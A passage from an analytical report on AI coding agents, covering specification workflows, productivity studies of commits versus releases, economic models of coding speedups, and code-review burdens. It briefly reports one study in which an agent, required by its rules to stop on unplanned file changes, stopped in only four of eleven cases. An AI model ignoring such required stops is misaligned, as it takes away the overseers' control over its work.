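Some developers write a separate description of how the parts of a system fit together. Jin (2026), in *Formal Architecture Descriptors as Navigation Primitives for AI Coding Agents*, gave an agent 24 tasks that required finding the right place in a project of about 22,000 lines. With a description, the agent needed 33–44% fewer steps, but its accuracy rose only from 54% to 58–63%. In a second test, on 15 tasks in another project, an AI-generated description of about 170 lines raised accuracy from 80% to 100%, while a hand-refined version four times as long raised it to 87%.

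Jin blames outdated descriptions for five tasks that the agent failed in every condition of the first test. This can't be the full explanation, since the agent also failed them without any description. In records of 7,012 real sessions, the agent's behaviour became more uniform after Jin introduced the descriptions, but sessions in which it read them went no better than the others. Both Jin and Pei (2026) tested their own designs. Pei's system, *WebDesignIter*, writes web interfaces, and removing the supplied design knowledge cut its first-attempt pass rate by 11.4 percentage points, more than removing any other component.

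An AI-generated description of a system can save an agent some searching, but if the AI works only from the code, an engineer still has to write down what the code leaves out, such as weekend restarts.

### Case studies of written specifications

A specification goes further than an instruction file by setting out, before anyone writes the code, what a particular change must do. Most of the evidence for working this way comes from people describing their own projects, with no comparison group.

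*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes a single developer's program of 717,725 lines, which was written on the assumption that a window would stay open while an AI model answered a request. Abenhaïm wanted users to be able to close the window and reopen it later without losing any of the answer, which meant removing an assumption that much of the surrounding code depended on.

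The agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, first wrote a specification covering 110 files. In each of 14 further sessions, it corrected the specification by comparing it with the existing code. These sessions produced about 85 corrections and expanded the specification to 160 files as the agent found dependencies it had missed. Abenhaïm then froze the specification, and the agent wrote the code in under two and a half hours. It then checked the code against the specification 17 times, making 116 more corrections, until two checks in a row found nothing to correct. The finished change touched 189 files, took three days and cost $2,430. Abenhaïm did not review the code and saw no bugs in about thirty later sessions of use.

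The list of files grew by 45% without anyone telling the agent what it had missed. The agent could uncover these dependencies by reading repeatedly because they were in the code, though hidden from a first reading. The purpose of the change had to come from Abenhaïm's request, which described the fault that made it necessary, what should survive when the window closed, and when a stop button should appear. The agent also worked from about 250,000 characters of standing instructions, including hundreds of rules that Abenhaïm had collected from earlier failures.

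Thirty sessions by the program's only developer are a limited test, and two checks by the same model that found no faults don't prove that none remain. Abenhaïm's view that ordinary refactoring could not have achieved the change is a personal judgment. The case shows that the method worked once, on a system its author knew thoroughly.

Such methods ran into trouble with undocumented knowledge at a Brazilian bank. In *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026), one engineer with four AI agents built five features for a digital signature platform in three sprints. The bank had planned six sprints for a team of four. The engineer accepted 90% of the generated code without structural changes, and the most frequent source of rework was undocumented agreements about how older systems exchange data. The engineer had four years' experience with the bank's technology and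 business, and Vilas Boas and colleagues think the arrangement depended on this knowledge. One of them took part in the project and collected the data, and the study compares the result with a plan rather than with a real team's work.

Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, analysed nine features from their own projects, five of which were books or research documents rather than software. In their process, a person approves each document before the next step and a separate agent reviews it. In the four projects with surviving reports, the reviewing agent found faults serious enough to block 15 of 20 documents at first reading. The agent in charge of the process recorded unplanned file changes in 11 of 247 checks. Its rules required it to stop work every time, but it did so in only four of those cases.

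### Whether engineers lose knowledge when AI writes the code

Naur called a program dead once the team that understood it had broken up, even if the program still ran. If engineers build their understanding partly by writing code, having AI write it could have a similar effect while the team is still together.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the best-known experiment on this. It recruited 52 engineers, most of them junior, who had used Python at least weekly for a year or more. They had to learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that was new to all of them. Some were randomly assigned to a group that could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, while the rest had only documentation and web search. All of them completed two coding tasks and then took a quiz on the concepts they had used.

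Shen and Tamkin found that AI use weakened conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, all of which engineers need to check an agent's work. In their study, the group with AI scored around 50% on the quiz and the group without it around 65%, according to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, a difference that could be due to chance.

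How people used the assistant seemed to matter. InfoQ (2026) reports that participants who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it generate the code scored below 40%. But participants chose how to use it, so those keener to learn may have asked more questions.

Participants in the trial spent less than half an hour learning something new, with a chat assistant much weaker than late-2026 agents. The trial did not test experienced engineers on systems they already understood, or follow participants long enough to see whether their knowledge faded. Experienced engineers are most like the participants when they use an unfamiliar library or join a new project. The results suggest that letting AI write the code in those situations can leave an engineer less able to review the next change.

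A later experiment, *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), found that coding agents "improve productivity but harm understanding". One of its tools was a chatbot that answered questions about syntax but had to refuse to debug code or write any part of the project, so it helped only with typing and left the rest of the work to the person.

In Abenhaïm's project, an expert developer skimmed the specification and never inspected the code, so it's again unclear who holds the theory of the rebuilt part. A future agent can read the 55-page specification, but Naur would expect trouble when someone wants a change that it doesn't cover.

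### Whether the gap will close

There are good reasons to think agents will soon know much more about the systems they work on. They can read far more code than a new colleague could, search the history of changes for the reason behind an odd line, and ask the engineer about anything they can't find. In Jin's tests, a written description helped a stronger model less than a weaker one, presumably because the stronger model found what it needed more easily on its own. The agent in Abenhaïm's project identified dozens of affected files by itself.

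Experiments also tend to give agents less information than a new colleague would get. Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the history of the 12 lesser-known projects, so agents working on those could not look up past decisions. METR's agents had no reviewer to respond to. OpenAI points out that people wrote the original issues behind the benchmark tasks for human collaboration, often with long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. An agent that sees only the description may fail because it lacks the rest of the conversation. In Abdo and Brom's process, by contrast, the agent starts by interviewing the user, one question at a time.

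But an agent asks only if it notices that something is missing. Claude had no doubts about the swapped fuel reserves, and the agents in the November experiment often didn't realise at first that the test command they ran tested nothing. Agents also don't reliably keep what they learn. When they worked around the outdated instruction, they left it in place for agents in the next session to run into again.

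Agents will therefore probably gain some kinds of system knowledge sooner than others. They can already recover many dependencies from code by checking repeatedly, and they follow conventions closely once someone has written them down. They can learn the reasons for past choices only where engineers recorded them. Someone has to tell them about private business rules and what people do around the software.

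An agent with access to the online shop's server logs might discover the weekend restarts, if the logs record them. Otherwise, before writing the retry, it could ask whether anything outside the code ever resends a payment. An engineer can put the answer in the instruction file, but will have to remember to update it if the staff stop restarting the queue.

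## Why does far more code lead to only a little more released software?

Even an agent that knows everything relevant about a system only produces a proposed change. People still have to check it, combine it with other work and release it, and extra code piles up behind the slowest of these steps. In a May 2026 study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, Demirer and colleagues estimated that three generations of AI tools together raised commits by 180% but releases by only 30%. Part of that gap reflects a real limit on how fast people can finish software, and part comes from how the researchers counted.

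### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues used a matched event study, which compares what happens after developers adopt a tool with what happens to similar developers who haven't. They paired each adopter with a similarly active developer who had opened a pull request around the same date one year earlier. They went back a year because many developers who seemed not to use AI in 2025 were probably using it privately. The two groups' activity had moved in parallel before adoption.

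The researchers identified users of AI coding tools from Microsoft's records and from public traces, such as a CLAUDE.md file or a pull request opened by an agent. To study autocomplete, they looked at people who subscribed to GitHub Copilot in 2022, when it offered only autocomplete. Activity jumped in the first weeks after adoption while people experimented, so the main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30.

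| What the researchers counted each week | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Projects with a release | +10% | +20% | not estimated | +30% |

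The study's most quoted figure, a 741% rise in lines of code, is for interactive agents alone. Its headline increases in commits, 40%, 140% and 180%, are cumulative across the three kinds of tool. The cumulative increases in pull requests were smaller, at 11%, 76% and 148%, though Quartz described the commit figures as increases in code submitted for review.

The researchers never followed one group of developers through all three generations, so the sums combine estimates from different people in different years. The 2022 Copilot subscribers had been about three times as active as the developers who took up agents in 2025. The 30% for releases also leaves out autonomous agents, because the researchers couldn't tell from the data how much an agent contributed to a release. The fairest comparison is within one generation, such as interactive agents, which roughly doubled commits and raised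 releases by a fifth.

### Which developers gained most

Demirer and colleagues compared developers by how active they had been before adopting a tool, not by experience. This matters a lot because they averaged each person's percentage change. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, although their combined commits rise by only 11%.

The next table shows how interactive agents affected developers with different starting points. The researchers ranked people separately for each measure, so the same person may appear in different rows.

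| Earlier level on that measure | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | +13,109% | +1,285% | +262% | +59% |
| Fifth tenth | +220% | +91% | +86% | +35% |
| Ninth tenth | +14% | +25% | +26% | +10% |
| Highest tenth | −3% | +12% | +9% | −1% |

The huge increases in code come from people who had written very little public code before. Among developers in the ninth decile, commits and pull requests rose more than lines of code did, and releases rose least. For these developers, the increase therefore did not shrink at every step from writing code to releasing software.

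The figures for the highest tenth are less certain. A few very large uploads can dominate a count of lines, and the researchers' cap on extreme values probably affects the heaviest users most. Low public activity also doesn't mean little experience, since many engineers do their main work in private projects. According to Microsoft's records, only 24% of people who used GitHub's autonomous agent in November 2025 had left a public trace of that use. Still, an engineer who writes code full time is probably closer to the bottom rows of the table than to the 741% average.

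### A check with tools that contain no AI

People often adopt a new tool at the start of a busy period, so the extra work they do then could look like an effect of the tool. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by applying the same method to GitHub Pro, a paid subscription without AI features, and Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run.

Commits rose by 23% after people began using Docker, compared with 109% for interactive agents. Docker itself may make people more productive, so the researchers treat 23% as the largest increase that could come from people starting to use a tool during a busy period. The much larger rise for agents is good evidence that they increased coding.

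The evidence on releases is much weaker. Releases rose by 20% after people adopted interactive agents and by 10% after they adopted autocomplete, but they also rose by 12% after people adopted Docker. Both the agent and Docker estimates are uncertain, so the 8-point gap between them could be chance, and the true effect of agents on releases may be even smaller than 20%.

Autocomplete's effect on lines of code is also doubtful. Lines changed rose by 228% among Copilot subscribers, but they also rose by 179% among GitHub Pro subscribers in the same year. The second estimate is very imprecise. This matters because the researchers used autocomplete alone to estimate how strongly the later steps limit output.

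### The weak-link model

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a weak-link model. Economists use such models for products that need every step done well, so the scarcest step limits the whole. In this model, lines of code make up files, files make up commits, and so on up to releases. Each stage combines the output of the stage below with effort at that stage, such as reviewing a change or deciding what goes into a release.

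Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A*, while people put in the same effort as before at the next. The next stage's output then grows by the factor

gain = [*θ* · *A*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*s* − 1)/*s*

Here *θ* measures how heavily a stage depends on the one below. If *θ* is 0.75, a 1% increase in material from below initially raises the stage's output by 0.75%. The elasticity of substitution, *s*, measures how easily extra material makes up for limited human effort. If *s* is near zero, the stage needs the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If *s* is large, a large amount of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

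The values that best fit the autocomplete results are *θ* = 0.75 and *s* = 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the predicted gain in files is

[0.75 × 3.28^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3) ≈ 1.54

or 54%, close to the measured 51%. Feeding 1.54 back into the formula gives the gain in commits, and so on. The predictions for the remaining stages are 30%, 19%, 13% and 9%, and the measured effects are 36%, 11%, 14% and 10%.

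Most of the gain is lost at the first step. Once there is plenty of code, adding more has little effect. With these values, an unlimited supply of code would raise files by 59% and releases by 9%, about the same as tripling the code.

Interactive agents increased output at every stage by more than the extra code alone would predict. From the additional lines, the model predicts 32% more commits and 9% more releases, but the measured increases were 109% and 20%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents also help at later stages, such as by summarising changes and finding relevant context for a reviewer. Autonomous agents match the predictions for commits but far exceed them for pull requests, which they open themselves. So the bottleneck seems to move toward later stages as the tools take over more of the work.

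The researchers call the model highly stylised and the 0.25 suggestive. The model fits two adjustable numbers to only five effects and assumes the same two numbers at every stage. If a busy period explains much of the 228%, then *A* is too large and the calculation overestimates how much the later stages absorb.

### When engineers can move their time

The calculation also assumes that people's effort at each stage stays fixed. An engineer who saves hours on code can spend them on design, review or releases, which loosens the limit. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, derives a formula for this case:

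*U* = [*b* · *g*^(*s*−1) + (1 − *b*)]^(1/(*s*−1))

*U* is the factor by which the engineer's total output grows, *b* is the share of time spent coding before AI, and *g* is how many times faster AI makes coding. The elasticity *s* now describes the trade-off between code and everything else the engineer does. If *s* is 0.5 and coding becomes 1% faster, the engineer gets the most done by producing about 0.5% more code relative to other work. The formula assumes that engineers divide their time in the most productive way.

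Setting *s* to zero turns the exponents into −1:

*U* = 1 / [(1 − *b*) + *b*/*g*]

Amdahl's law, with its fixed ceiling of 1/(1 − *b*), is the special case in which every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work. The next table uses an engineer who spent 8 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, so *b* = 0.2.

| Elasticity *s* | Output if coding is 10 times as fast | Output if coding takes no time |
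|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.22x | 1.25x |
| 0.25 | 1.27x | 1.35x |
| 0.5 | 1.34x | 1.56x |
| 1 | 1.58x | no ceiling |
| 2 | 2.80x | no ceiling |

(At exactly *s* = 1 the formula divides by zero, but as *s* approaches 1 its value approaches *g*^*b*.)

On the online shop's payment system, *s* is probably close to zero. Each change needs its own design decisions and checks, and a second version of the retry loop can't replace knowing about the weekend queue. *s* is higher for dashboards because they can replace other work more easily. An analyst may learn as much from three dashboards that an agent built in an hour as from a day of studying sales figures.

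The same elasticity can therefore imply quite different gains in output under the two formulas. If *s* is 0.25 and code has a weight of one half, an unlimited supply of code raises output by only 26% when effort elsewhere is fixed. If the engineer can move the saved time to other work, output rises to 2.5 times its old level. So the elasticity of 0.25 from Demirer and colleagues doesn't rule out large gains for engineers who are free to change how they spend the day.

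The time share has to be measured before AI. Cunningham gives the example of a task that takes 10% of someone's time and becomes five times as fast. If *s* is 2 and the 10% is the share before AI, output grows by 40%. If it is the share afterward, output grows by only 8.7%, because the task took just 2% of the time until AI made it worth doing more often. A company that first measures its engineers' time after everyone has an agent can easily use the wrong share.

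Cunningham also doubts that a single elasticity is enough when the speedup is very large. If someone found a way to turn lead into gold, people would start making ordinary things from gold, but nobody could have predicted how many from their purchases at the old price. Similarly, engineers' habits before agents may be a poor guide to what they do with code that takes almost no effort.

### What eight times the code implies at Anthropic

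In July 2026, Kwa used the same formula to work backward from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's contributors merged per day. Outsiders don't know *g*, the speedup per hour of coding, but they can see *M*, the growth in total code, which also depends on how much time people now spend coding. The two are related by

*M* = *g*^*s* / *U*^(*s*−1)

Kwa assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, so *b* = 0.5, and that AI sped up only coding. If *s* is 1, people still spend half their time coding, *g* equals *M*, and *U* is 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

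Other elasticities give almost the same answer, because the effect of substituting more or less easily between code and other work is nearly canceled by the change in the implied coding speedup. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will shift away from coding, so coding must have become extremely fast for the amount of code to grow eightfold. That frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they will code nearly all day, so a much smaller speedup is enough to explain the same growth.

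The cancellation is a coincidence of the number 8. Near *s* = 1, a change in the elasticity affects *U* in proportion to

−ln *M* + (ln *M*)²/2

which is zero when *M* is e², or about 7.4. For *M* = 8 it is 0.08, which is almost nothing. For *M* = 45 it is 3.4.

Anthropic has since reported a much larger figure. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) reports, from the company's securities filing, that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Applying Kwa's method to both figures, again with *b* = 0.5, gives the following.

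| Elasticity *s* | 8x the code: coding speedup, share of time spent coding | 8x the code: total output | 45x the code: coding speedup, share of time spent coding | 45x the code: total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x, 17% | 2.7x | 550x, 4% | 3.7x |
| 1 | 8x, 50% | 2.8x | 45x, 50% | 6.7x |
| 1.5 | 5.7x, 70% | 2.9x | 27x, 84% | 9.6x |
| 2 | 4.8x, 83% | 2.9x | 23x, 96% | 12.2x |

The elasticity hardly changes the answer with eight times the code, but changes it more than threefold with 45 times. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing the share of time its engineers now spend coding. If that share is still about half, *s* is close to 1.

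The two figures may not measure the same thing. The first compares the second quarter with the average for 2021–2024, and the second compares the third quarter with 2024 alone. The different baselines should matter little, since Anthropic reports that lines merged per engineer stayed constant over those four years. But output was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, then 5.8 times, then 8 times, and at those growth rates it would have reached only 11 to 19 times in the third quarter. Either output suddenly grew much faster than that, or code or engineers were counted differently in the filing than in the earlier report.

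The answer also depends heavily on *b*. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what people thought reasonable for AI researchers. Most studies of ordinary software engineers have found that they spend between 5% and 29% of their time writing code. With *b* = 0.2, eight times the code implies about 1.5 times the output, for any elasticity between 0.5 and 2. So an engineering manager elsewhere shouldn't expect eight times the code to bring 2.8 times the output.

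The share of code that AI writes is even less informative. AI wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026, and LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) put the share at 90% in October. As Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out, nobody knows how to convert such a share into a speedup. An engineer could have an agent write every line they would otherwise have typed and still finish no earlier.

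### Wordier code

If AI takes more lines to do the same job, lines of code will grow faster than commits or releases even when nothing delays the later stages. This probably explains part of the drop from 741% more lines to 109% more commits. It can't easily explain the drop from 109% more commits to 20% more releases, because longer code doesn't change how much each commit contributes to a release. Demirer and colleagues found the same pattern of shrinking gains with autocomplete, where a person accepts or rejects each suggestion.

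Kwa's estimate is more vulnerable because it starts from lines of code. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In METR's early-2025 trial, pull requests contained about 1.8 times as many added lines when developers could use AI, though the plausible range is 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing 8 by 1.8 leaves about 4.4 times the code. Kwa also adjusts for AI speeding up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. Together, the two adjustments reduce the gain to 1.8–2.1x.

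Kwa thinks wordy code probably inflates the line count by at most about two times, but isn't confident in a lower limit. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code by the end of 2025, and output per person then more than tripled in two quarters. For wordiness to explain that increase, newer models would have to write much wordier code than earlier ones, and Kwa's impression is that they don't. But people who no longer have time to read the code may let it grow longer.

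### Code of little value

Some of the extra code may add something new but of little value, such as extra dashboards, which make the gain in speed look larger than the gain in value. The formula already accounts for some of this, because with a low elasticity each additional piece of code adds less. When Kwa corrects for low-stakes code but not for wordiness, the gain is 2.3x to 2.7x. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x, and Kwa thinks a gain below 2x is unlikely.

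Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who worked on the organisation's trials, suggested that code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code, for a gain of only 1.6x if *s* is 1.

Rush's numbers would also remove an apparent conflict with the GitHub study. Kwa argues that *s* must be at least 0.5, because a lower value would require absurd speedups to produce eight times the code. With *s* = 0.25, coding would have to be about 270 times as fast and take up 1.5% of people's time. But if useful code has grown only 2.5 times, the same elasticity requires coding to be about six times as fast and take up 20% of their time, which is quite believable. The gain would then be about 1.9x. The two elasticities needn't match anyway, because they describe different trade-offs.

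The growth in new software varies by platform. Demirer and colleagues found that about 100,000 new iPhone apps appeared in April 2026, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 a month before agents spread. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. Google's Android store stopped shrinking and recovered modestly, while SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, did not change.

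The new apps did not attract more use in total. In their first three months, the iPhone apps released each month received about as many ratings in total in 2025 as in 2024, and downloads of new Android apps were also roughly stable. Use of new Chrome extensions fell, but it had already been falling. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

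Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps brought users little benefit, but their data also fit another explanation. People have limited time for apps, and search results show only so many, so if twice as many apps appeared, each would attract fewer users even at the same quality. Ratings and downloads also miss any value in software that people build for their own use. The researchers can't separate these explanations, and some of the new apps may exist only because AI created demand for them.

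### Delays before release

Code written today may not reach users for months, a possibility Quartz raised. The GitHub data offer some support, since the effect on commits appeared immediately after adoption while the effect on releases built up gradually. The estimates stop after 30 weeks, so they could miss gains that take longer to appear.

Delay seems unlikely to explain most of the gap, however. To calculate a percentage change, the researchers had to exclude anyone whose projects had released nothing in the weeks before adoption, which left only about 12% of the people who took up agents. Those people typically worked on projects that released software about every two weeks. Such projects don't need half a year to ship finished work, though a large feature might take that long.

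Among people who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025. Autocomplete's effect did not rise in 2022, when the underlying model stayed the same, so Demirer and colleagues infer that better models mattered more than practice. Their data end in early February 2026, and any effect of the stronger models on releases would mostly have come later.

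### What a release count leaves out

The release measure records whether a project put out at least one release in a given week, not how much each release contained. A release with ten new features counts the same as one that corrects a spelling mistake. A project that ships every second Friday will keep doing so however much code its developers write, and one that already ships every week can't score any higher. This could be why releases didn't rise among developers whose projects had released most often.

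The measure also credits a developer with releases from any project they had worked on in the previous 12 weeks, even if colleagues did most of the work. In a large team, one person's extra output may therefore not affect the measure. The count of projects can miss extra output too, because an engineer who gets twice as much done on the same payment system still works on one project. A small increase in projects therefore isn't evidence that something is blocking the work.

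For these reasons, the 20% rise in releases doesn't measure the growth in finished software. It is too low if releases became larger, and too high if busy periods explain part of it, as the comparison with Docker suggests. Quartz goes too far in concluding that writing code was never the bottleneck, because commits and pull requests rose substantially and a count of releases doesn't show whether users got more from each one.

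Many experienced engineers also work on software that the study leaves out, such as internal systems and private company code. The online shop probably updates its website whenever someone merges a change and never publishes a numbered release. If an agent helped its engineers fix the retry and add five dashboards in one week, they would have six pull requests and no releases, and the retry fix would count the same as each dashboard.

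## What does the extra code cost in review and maintenance?

The most visible burden of extra code is reviewing it. Someone had to review each of the shop's six pull requests before merging it, however quickly the agent had written it. At the company that set out to double its merged pull requests, the number each reviewer handled also doubled. It is less clear whether the extra code also makes software harder to maintain. Two studies of open-source projects found that complexity rose and stayed high, while a controlled experiment found no maintenance penalty.

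### How the company reached its target

The company, which sells software to other businesses, set its target in June 2025 and gave its engineers a year to reach it. It didn't limit spending on AI tools. Its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

Developers opened 21.2 pull requests a month on average in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this came from each person's use of AI, He and colleagues fitted this model to the company's records:

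log(pull requests) = developer + month + 0.11 × adopted + 0.025 × log(1 + AI lines)

The developer and month terms serve the same purpose as the engineer and week terms in the Microsoft model of Copilot use. "Adopted" is 1 in months when the developer used AI and 0 otherwise. "AI lines" is the amount of code AI had written for that developer up to the previous month. Output rose by about 12% (e^0.11) when a developer started using AI, and by roughly another 1.7% each time the accumulated AI lines doubled. By April 2026, the two effects together had raised output to 1.46 times its level without AI.

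The rest of the doubling came in early 2026 and also occurred among colleagues who didn't use AI. Better models, AI review bots or something unrelated to AI may have caused it, so the effect of AI on the company's output could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.1 times. The 1.46 estimate is also uncertain, because productive developers accumulate AI lines faster, which makes continued use look more effective than it is. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted, give average gains of 14% and 18%, and either figure could be due to chance.

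The gain was 27% for engineers in the ordinary grades, 42% for seniors and 39% for the staff grade above them, but these differences could also be due to chance. The age of the code mattered more. Adopters opened 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022 but only 12% more in older ones, and the 12% rise was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the result fits the slowdown in METR's first trial, where the projects were about ten years old on average.

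The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. The company's code grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million between 2024 and 2026, and its engineers now have to maintain all of it.

### Who reviewed the extra pull requests

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. AI review bots handled much of the review work this gap created.

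| Kind of review | Share of pull requests at first | Share by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote at least one comment | 39% | 21% |
| A person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The change is larger in numbers than in percentages because the total also grew, to about 310 pull requests at the end for every 100 at the start. Based on those percentages, pull requests with a written comment from a person rose from 39 to about 65, those approved without comment from 50 to about 145, and those that no person reviewed from 11 to about 100.

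The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A reviewer may approve silently after reading a change closely and finding nothing wrong, but reviewers elsewhere describe less careful reviewing. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. Among respondents who could compare, 47% said it had become more common for them to review less thoroughly than they wanted, and 19% said it had become less common. One interviewee said of colleagues in a hurry, "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

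Careful review also became slower at the company with the doubling target. Pull requests that it labelled as created by AI took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They drew about 9% more comments but no more rounds of revision, which suggests that reviewers needed more time to understand the code, rather than that it needed more repair. Before the volume grew, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written comments took more than about 63 hours to finish. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up by sending a smaller share of changes through careful review.

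Public projects on GitHub seem to have moved in the opposite direction. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that over half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones. But these figures depend on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had instructed the agent. The equivalent figure for human-written ones was 21.5%.

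### Why flat reverts may not show lasting harm

Reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly as a share of pull requests at the company with the doubling target. They should have risen if thinner review had let more faults through. In the 7 or 14 days after merging AI-labelled work, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against slower damage.

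A lower share of reverts can hide an increase in their number, because the total number of pull requests also grows. At April 2026 levels of use, reverts per developer had risen to 1.4 times their earlier level and all pull requests to 1.8 times. The share of reverts therefore fell by about a fifth, although each developer was undoing 40% more changes. Bug fixes per developer rose faster than pull requests as a whole, to 2.6 times their earlier level. The researchers didn't have the company's records of reported faults, so they couldn't tell whether engineers were using the time they saved to fix old faults or were repairing new ones.

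Reverts also miss problems that appear late or never cause a failure. Suppose the online shop merges a retry that works until staff restart the payment queue. The first double charge might come two months later, when other code already depends on the retry. The team would then write a new fix instead of undoing the old change, so a 14-day revert count would miss the problem. Code that works but takes twice as long to understand never gets reverted. The changes the company labels as AI-written may also be safer to begin with, which would make AI-written code look better than it is.

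DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for its 2025 report and found that about 90% used AI. According to Bhati's (2026) summary of the results in *Beyond Code Generation*, organisations that used more AI delivered changes faster, but their releases more often failed or needed repair. These are associations, because DORA compared organisations at one time and did not randomly assign AI. For example, teams under pressure to ship might both adopt more AI and have more failed releases.

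### Why reading unfamiliar code is slow

Armin Ronacher, a programmer known for his open-source work, argues in *The Final Bottleneck* (2026) that writing code used to take longer than reviewing it, so teams had no reason to slow down their programmers. He admits that reviewing may have felt slower, because pull requests sat in queues until someone got to them.

Agents reverse this, partly because the person submitting the code may not know it much better than the reviewer does. In threedots.tech's *The bottleneck isn't writing code anymore. It's understanding it* (August 2026), a developer describes a seemingly simple feature that grew to 50,000 lines. Like the htmx writer, this developer has to study generated code afterward, and may miss unusual cases that people discover while writing code by hand.

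Interviews and public writing suggest three further difficulties:

- **Missing reasons.** A reviewer normally checks code against what its author intended. If nobody decided why the code takes a particular form, the reviewer must first work out what it should do. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 49% said that authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change, and 26% said less often.
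- **Polished appearance.** Generated code often looks clean and conventional, which can lower a reviewer's guard. One of the five practitioners whom Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* described it as "functionally correct, but nobody understands why".
- **Lost signals of trust.** Reviewers used to read a reliable colleague's work more quickly. When they don't know how closely that colleague checked the agent, they can't. One interviewee said each pull request now needs "the exact same scrutiny as if an intern has written the code".

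Agarwal and colleagues drew the first two points from 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, which they sorted with a language model. They present the result as a theory to test, not a measurement, since the writers may repeat one another or be selling review tools. The survey also found one improvement, as respondents said that descriptions without the necessary context had become less common, perhaps because agents write the descriptions too.

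Another of the practitioners interviewed by Stolze and Strässle estimated that checking an agent's work takes three to four times as long as generating it. That ratio compares two steps of working with AI, so the whole job can still take less time than it did by hand. Suppose a change used to take four hours to write and half an hour for a colleague to review. An agent now writes it in 20 minutes, the author checks it for an hour, and the colleague also needs an hour because the change is larger and the reasons for it are less clear. The change takes 2 hours and 20 minutes of people's time instead of 4 hours and 30 minutes.

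But the author can now finish three changes in the four hours that one used to take, and the colleague's reviewing grows from half an hour to three hours. The pair still gets more done if the colleague can spare the extra two and a half hours. Otherwise, finished work piles up or someone approves it unread. The median respondent in Newman and colleagues' survey already spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review, although they sampled only people who had recently commented on pull requests.

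Review also takes the author's time. At Google, according to Bhati, an author spends about 60 minutes on the average change between sending it for review and submitting it, mostly answering comments and making corrections. An engineer who opens three times as many changes will spend three times as long on this, unless an agent handles part of it.

### Why the work falls on senior engineers

A reviewer needs to know what a change could break, and the team needs to trust the reviewer's approval. Both usually take years of work on the same system. When everyone produces more code, the reviews that require this knowledge go to the same few people.

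*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from before agents. The study covers Microsoft-owned open-source projects around June 2021, when GitHub released an early preview of Copilot. It uses difference-in-differences to compare projects in the languages Copilot officially supported with projects in other languages. Among contributors who had been least active, commits rose by 43.5% and pull requests by 17.7%. Core contributors, the experienced developers who maintain a project, reviewed 6.5% more but made 19% fewer commits of their own. Pull requests also needed 2.4% more rework before merging.

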